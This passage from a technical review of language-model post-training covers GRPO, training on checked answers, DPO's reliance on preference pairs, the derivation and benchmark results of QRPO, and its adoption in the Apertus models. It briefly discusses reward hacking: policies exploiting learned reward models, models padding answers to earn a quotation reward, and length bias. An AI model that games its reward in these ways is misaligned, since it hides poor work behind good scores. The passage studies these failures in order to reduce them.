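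Later evidence is more favourable to methods between fully online and fully offline training. Liu and colleagues' 2025 method alternates between generating responses and reusing them several times, and they report maths results comparable to those of many methods that need more compute. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100 processor for two days. SimpleRL-Zero, an online method that started from the same model and also used 8,000 training problems, took 32 of the faster H100 processors for a day and a half, or 48 processor-days against 2. The figures come from separate projects, so the comparison is rough, but the objection that online training needs too much compute clearly still applied after the 2024 comparisons.

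### Online training without a value network

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) removes PPO's value network, one of the algorithm's main computational demands. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, traces GRPO to the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper. According to *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), training the value network alongside the policy requires a lot of computing resources when models are large.

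GRPO generates a group of responses to the same prompt. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. The right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

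This avoids the difficulty Gulcehre and Cevher described in getting value functions to work on text, but it gives every token in a response the same credit. If a derivation is sound except for an error in its last line, training makes the correct steps less likely too. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies this as a basic limit on multi-step reasoning and suggests rewards for intermediate steps or separate baselines for each token.

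GRPO weakens the objection that PPO needs too much compute, but it still trains online and needs several responses to each prompt. It does even less to address the instability that Moalla and colleagues found. On Phoenix, the policy's features failed while the value network's were still sound, so removing the value network, as GRPO does, would not have repaired them. GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping, which limits changes in output probabilities but not in the features.

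### Training on checked answers

After DeepSeek's R1 model came out in 2025, online training spread quickly for problems where a program can check the answer. If the check replaces the reward model and GRPO replaces the value network, a developer has two fewer large networks to run. More importantly for Gulcehre's argument, there is no learned reward to exploit.

The method has its own weakness, which Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) isolated in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by rewarding models only for producing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which started with about a 3.5% chance of producing it, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. A policy receives no reward until it happens to generate the right answer. ReST's filter has the same limitation, since it can select only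 from responses the model generated, whereas a fixed dataset can include good answers from people or stronger models.

Online sampling can also narrow the range of problems a model can solve. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that training on checked answers reinforces a model's performance on problems it already does well on, and that this interferes with its ability to solve others it could solve before. Because the reward is always correct, a better checker would not help.

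Partial credit helps with rare answers. When Clay and colleagues rewarded text for being close to the quotation, models could learn the quotation even from a negligible starting probability. For a competition maths problem, they had a language model judge whether a solution reached any of five intermediate results. They could specify those results because they were training on a single problem. A developer who wants to give partial credit across thousands of problems needs a more general judge, which brings back a learned reward that the policy may exploit.

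Even an exact check needs careful design. The film-quotation reward required only that the quotation appear somewhere in the response, so Clay and colleagues added a length penalty to stop models from earning it by rambling. Gulcehre's objection that rewards can be exploited is much weaker in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked, than in tasks without an answer key.

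## Preference data and learning from single scores, 2025 to 2026

Some tasks, such as writing a letter from Santa, have no answer key, so a developer who wants a model to do them well still needs someone's judgement. That judgement is usually recorded as a preference between two responses. Gulcehre criticises both the limits of what such a pair can express and the way DPO uses it. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), which he developed with two colleagues at the CLAIRE laboratory, instead learns from a separate score for each response.

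### What a preference pair leaves out

Both faults that Gulcehre and Cevher find in DPO come from the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula cannot represent circular preferences, because a response would then need a higher score than itself. People can still have such preferences if they apply several standards at once. They might prefer letter A to B because it is kinder, B to C because it is funnier, and C to A because it is shorter.

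The other problem arises when one response in a pair wins every comparison, which is common because many datasets have only one judgement per pair. Bradley–Terry predicts a 100% preference only if the gap between the two scores is infinite, so DPO keeps widening the gap and pushes the losing response's probability towards zero. A stronger KL penalty slows this but doesn't stop it. IPO avoids the problem by aiming for a fixed gap.

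Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, add that a preference pair doesn't show how good either response is. Suppose a rater would score two letters 9 and 8 out of 10, and two others 3 and 2. Both pairs record only that the first letter is better than the second. DPO therefore pushes down the 8 in the first pair, though it may be better than anything the policy writes, and favours the 3 in the second, though it may be worse.

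### Annotation cost and noise

Matrenok and colleagues also write that people can give ratings more easily than preferences. Gulcehre and Cevher teach nearly the opposite about open-ended tasks like the Santa letter, saying "it is easier to compare relatively". Both can be true, because a rating needs only one response, while a comparison spares the rater from deciding what a score of 7 means. Neither source measures how long annotators take or what they cost. When Gulcehre complains that RLHF is expensive, he is referring to computing.

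The closest thing to a complaint about noise is the claim, on a slide, that DPO assumes people follow a "strictly rational, noise-free decision-making process". This is too strong, because in DPO's Bradley–Terry model people sometimes pick the lower-scoring response. But the model doesn't account for errors unrelated to the gap in scores, such as those of a rater who clicks at random or always picks the longer answer.

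In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, presented at the ICML conference, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trace reward hacking partly to noisy annotations and to biases such as a preference for longer responses. They keep the preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry formula but build each score from a sparse set of non-negative factors, which leaves less room for accidental features of the text to affect it. Their reward model substantially reduced overoptimization. Developers can therefore repair some of the harm from noisy pairs by changing the reward model while still training on pairs.

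### How DPO cancels the normalising term

DPO needs pairs for a mathematical reason. Written out in full, the best policy under the KL penalty is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The normalising term Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. It equals the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses to the prompt. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

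A developer who knew Z could take any scored response and calculate how likely the policy should make it. But nobody can list every possible response to compute Z exactly, and estimating it from samples works badly because the exponential gives nearly all the weight to a few rare, high-scoring responses. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate needs about 10⁴⁰ samples if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1.

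DPO gets rid of Z by subtraction. Two responses to the same prompt share the same Z, so it drops out of the difference between their rewards:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log[π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)]

DPO replaces π* in this difference with the policy being trained, then puts the result into the Bradley–Terry formula to get the predicted probability P that people prefer y₁. It minimises −ln P over the recorded preferences, without calculating Z.

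The drawback is that only the gap between the two responses matters, so both can become less likely while probability shifts to responses that nobody has judged, as in the example by Xu, Fu and colleagues. REBEL, a related method that fits the size of the reward difference rather than just its sign, has the same problem.

### How QRPO calculates it

QRPO keeps Z and changes the reward so that Z becomes easy to calculate. It replaces each score with a quantile, q, which is the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. A response that matches or beats 90% of them has a quantile of 0.9. If ties are rare, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses spread evenly between 0 and 1, however lopsided the original scores were. Averaging exp(q/β) over an even spread is a short integral:

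Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

This is the same number for every prompt. Training is then ordinary regression on single responses, with the squared error

(q − β log Z − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)])²

With β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203. A response at quantile 0.9 should become exp(9)/2,203, or about 3.7 times, as likely as under the reference model. One at the median should become about 0.07 times as likely. Training should raise the probability only of responses above quantile 0.77, the top 23% of the reference model's responses. At β = 0.01, it should raise the probability of only the top 5%.

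Matrenok and colleagues tested this on a dataset of preference pairs in which the preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. The break-even points imply that at β = 0.1 the preferred responses should become more likely and the rejected ones less likely, while at 0.01 and below both should become less likely, and the training runs matched these predictions. Probabilities can therefore still fall under QRPO, a behavior people criticize in DPO, but QRPO explains when to expect it.

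The best chat results came at β = 0.0003, far into the range where almost every training response becomes less likely. Improvement there depends on the lost probability happening to shift to better responses. Matrenok and colleagues saw models improve rapidly and then degrade sharply at such small values. For a model that must handle many kinds of task, they consider these values unsuitable and recommend a larger β and several rounds of training on fresh responses.

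Quantiles also give some protection against a faulty reward model, because a response can become at most about 1/β times as likely, however high its score. This limit is tenfold at β = 0.1 but over 3,000-fold at β = 0.0003, so the protection largely disappears in the setting that produced the best results. QRPO's ideal policy also resembles best-of-n sampling with n = 1/β + 1 (the best of 11 at β = 0.1). Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling overoptimises too.

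### Tests against DPO and its relatives

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a variant of DPO that divides a response's log-probability by its length. They trained 225 models with each method, searching the same learning rates, values of β and ways of preparing the data. In the chat experiments, all four methods relied on the same learned reward model, ArmoRM, which supplied the scores for QRPO and REBEL and ranked the pairs for DPO and SimPO.

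The coding test used LeetCode problems, where the reward is the share of tests that a program passes. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters started at 20.9%. DPO raised this to 30.2% and QRPO to 32.7%, while REBEL reached 26.1% and SimPO 22.3%. QRPO's lead over DPO is modest next to the spread between repeated runs, about one point for each method. Imitating correct solutions, the simple idea behind ReST, lowered the score to 18.8%. (They did not test ReST itself.)

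The chat evaluation was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The percentages below are win rates, statistically adjusted for answer length.

| Model and dataset | Before training | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 18.1 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
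| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 27.6 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 27.2 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

With Llama, QRPO clearly beat DPO and beat SimPO by a smaller margin. With Mistral, it roughly tied with SimPO on both datasets. Without the length adjustment, DPO did slightly better than QRPO on Mistral, scoring 49.8% against 46.6% on Magpie-Air and 39.0% against 36.7% on UltraFeedback.

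QRPO used surprisingly little of the score to get these results. It estimates each quantile from a sample of the reference model's responses, and on Magpie-Air that sample was a single response. The estimate could therefore only be 1, if the training response matched or beat the sampled one, or 0, if it did not. On UltraFeedback the sample was three responses, which allows four values. Larger samples helped when the policy trained on the reference model's own responses, but made little difference when it trained on better responses from a stronger model.

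The chat experiments are weak evidence for the original complaint that detailed scores are more useful than preferences. They better fit a narrower explanation, that QRPO compares each response with the reference model rather than with the other response in its pair, so two good responses can both become more likely.

Matrenok and colleagues ran every method offline and left a comparison with online methods such as GRPO to future work, so their results don't show whether QRPO can replace online training. A model, rather than human raters, scored the chat responses. Like ReST, QRPO passes on the reward model's mistakes, because a response that ArmoRM overrates gets a high quantile.

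### Length bias

Models trained on preferences tend to write longer answers whether or not the extra length helps. ArmoRM's developers had trained it to resist this bias, and Matrenok and colleagues tested whether that resistance carried over to the policies. They examined each policy's implied reward, which is β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's. In the Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, this reward rose with length for DPO and SimPO, but not for QRPO and REBEL. SimPO wrote shorter answers than DPO on average, yet its implied reward rose just as strongly with length.

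They conjecture that turning ArmoRM's scores into preferences discards its correction for length. REBEL's results support this because REBEL uses the size of the score differences. QRPO's results support it less because, in this setting, its signal was only a win or loss against one reference response.

QRPO also had this problem. The Llama model it trained on UltraFeedback had a raw win rate of 65.6%, which fell to 49.8% after the length adjustment, while DPO's rate on the same data rose from 34.3% to 39.4%. Length apparently contributed a good deal to the QRPO model's raw win rate.

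### How Apertus used QRPO

QRPO was soon tried at a much larger scale on Apertus, a family of fully open language models from EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The first models, released in September 2025, have 8 and 70 billion parameters. According to the technical report, *Apertus* (2025), the team aligned both with QRPO after supervised fine-tuning.

They divided the prompts by subject. An existing reward model, Skywork, scored the responses to about 380,000 uncontroversial prompts. Skywork had learned from 26 million preference pairs that people and AI had curated together, so the scores still depended indirectly on preference pairs and whatever noise and bias they contain.

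About 73,000 prompts touched on political, moral or cultural disputes. The team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of eleven principles for these prompts, and a Qwen model rated each response from 1 to 9 for how well it followed the charter. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, agreement with each principle averaged 97% among those with an opinion.

The team also compared single ratings with pairwise comparisons, using answers it had deliberately made worse in steps. The Qwen judge did slightly better when it compared two answers than when it rated one. To save computation, the team had it rate every response singly and then compare only the top five. This is weak evidence against the idea that single scores are simply better, although the judge was a model and people may judge differently.

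To estimate quantiles, the team also generated ten responses per prompt with the fine-tuned Apertus model, about 4.5 million in all. This took substantial computation, but they did it only once, before training, and could reuse the responses.

They also divided QRPO's β by the length of the response. A 50-token response then has a β of 0.1 and becomes more likely if it ranks above 0.77, while a 500-token response has a β of 0.01 and must rank above 0.95. This makes QRPO less mathematically exact, because the target probabilities are guaranteed to sum to one only if short and long responses have the same spread of quantiles. In practice, the length adjustment improved results for both QRPO and DPO.

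The comparison with DPO used the same responses for both methods. The two did about equally well on the 8-billion-parameter model, and QRPO did better on the 70-billion one. For each uncontroversial prompt, the team selected one response that beat all ten reference responses and one that fell below their 20th percentile. QRPO's training data therefore had mostly very high and very low quantiles, so fine distinctions between scores probably again contributed little to its advantage.

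The trial was not independent. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus*, the peer-reviewed account, list all three of QRPO's inventors as co-authors.

### Rivals and the return to DPO, 2026

Other methods that learn from single scores now compete with QRPO. Li, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Alignment Optimization*, also use a reward model to set an exact target probability for each response and train the policy offline to match it. They handle the normalising term, Z, differently from QRPO. They prove a relation between the values of Z for prompts that begin with the same text, and use it to separate differences in reward from the unknown constant. They report that the method consistently beat existing direct methods on several base models and prevented preferred responses from becoming less likely.

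Apertus, the most prominent user of QRPO, returned to preference pairs in version 1.5, which CSCS (2026) announced on 24 July. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a training pipeline that uses DPO where the first version used QRPO. The smaller model gets a further stage of self-distillation to align it with the charter. The contributors include Matrenok but not Gulcehre. The switch does not prove that QRPO failed, because the team also rebuilt much of the pipeline and added online training on checked answers before the DPO stage.

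The new DPO stage also moved partly online, using online pairs for the smaller model and a mix of online and offline pairs for the larger one. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that preference training worked better on responses sampled from the current policy.

Human ratings may become easier for the team to obtain. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant, Lumo, whose users can choose to send anonymised feedback on the model's responses. Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*, reports that this gives the researchers feedback from real-world use for the first time. DPO needs pairs of responses, so it cannot directly use a rating of a single reply. QRPO cannot use that rating alone either, because computing a quantile also requires people or a reward model to score the reference model's responses to the same prompt.
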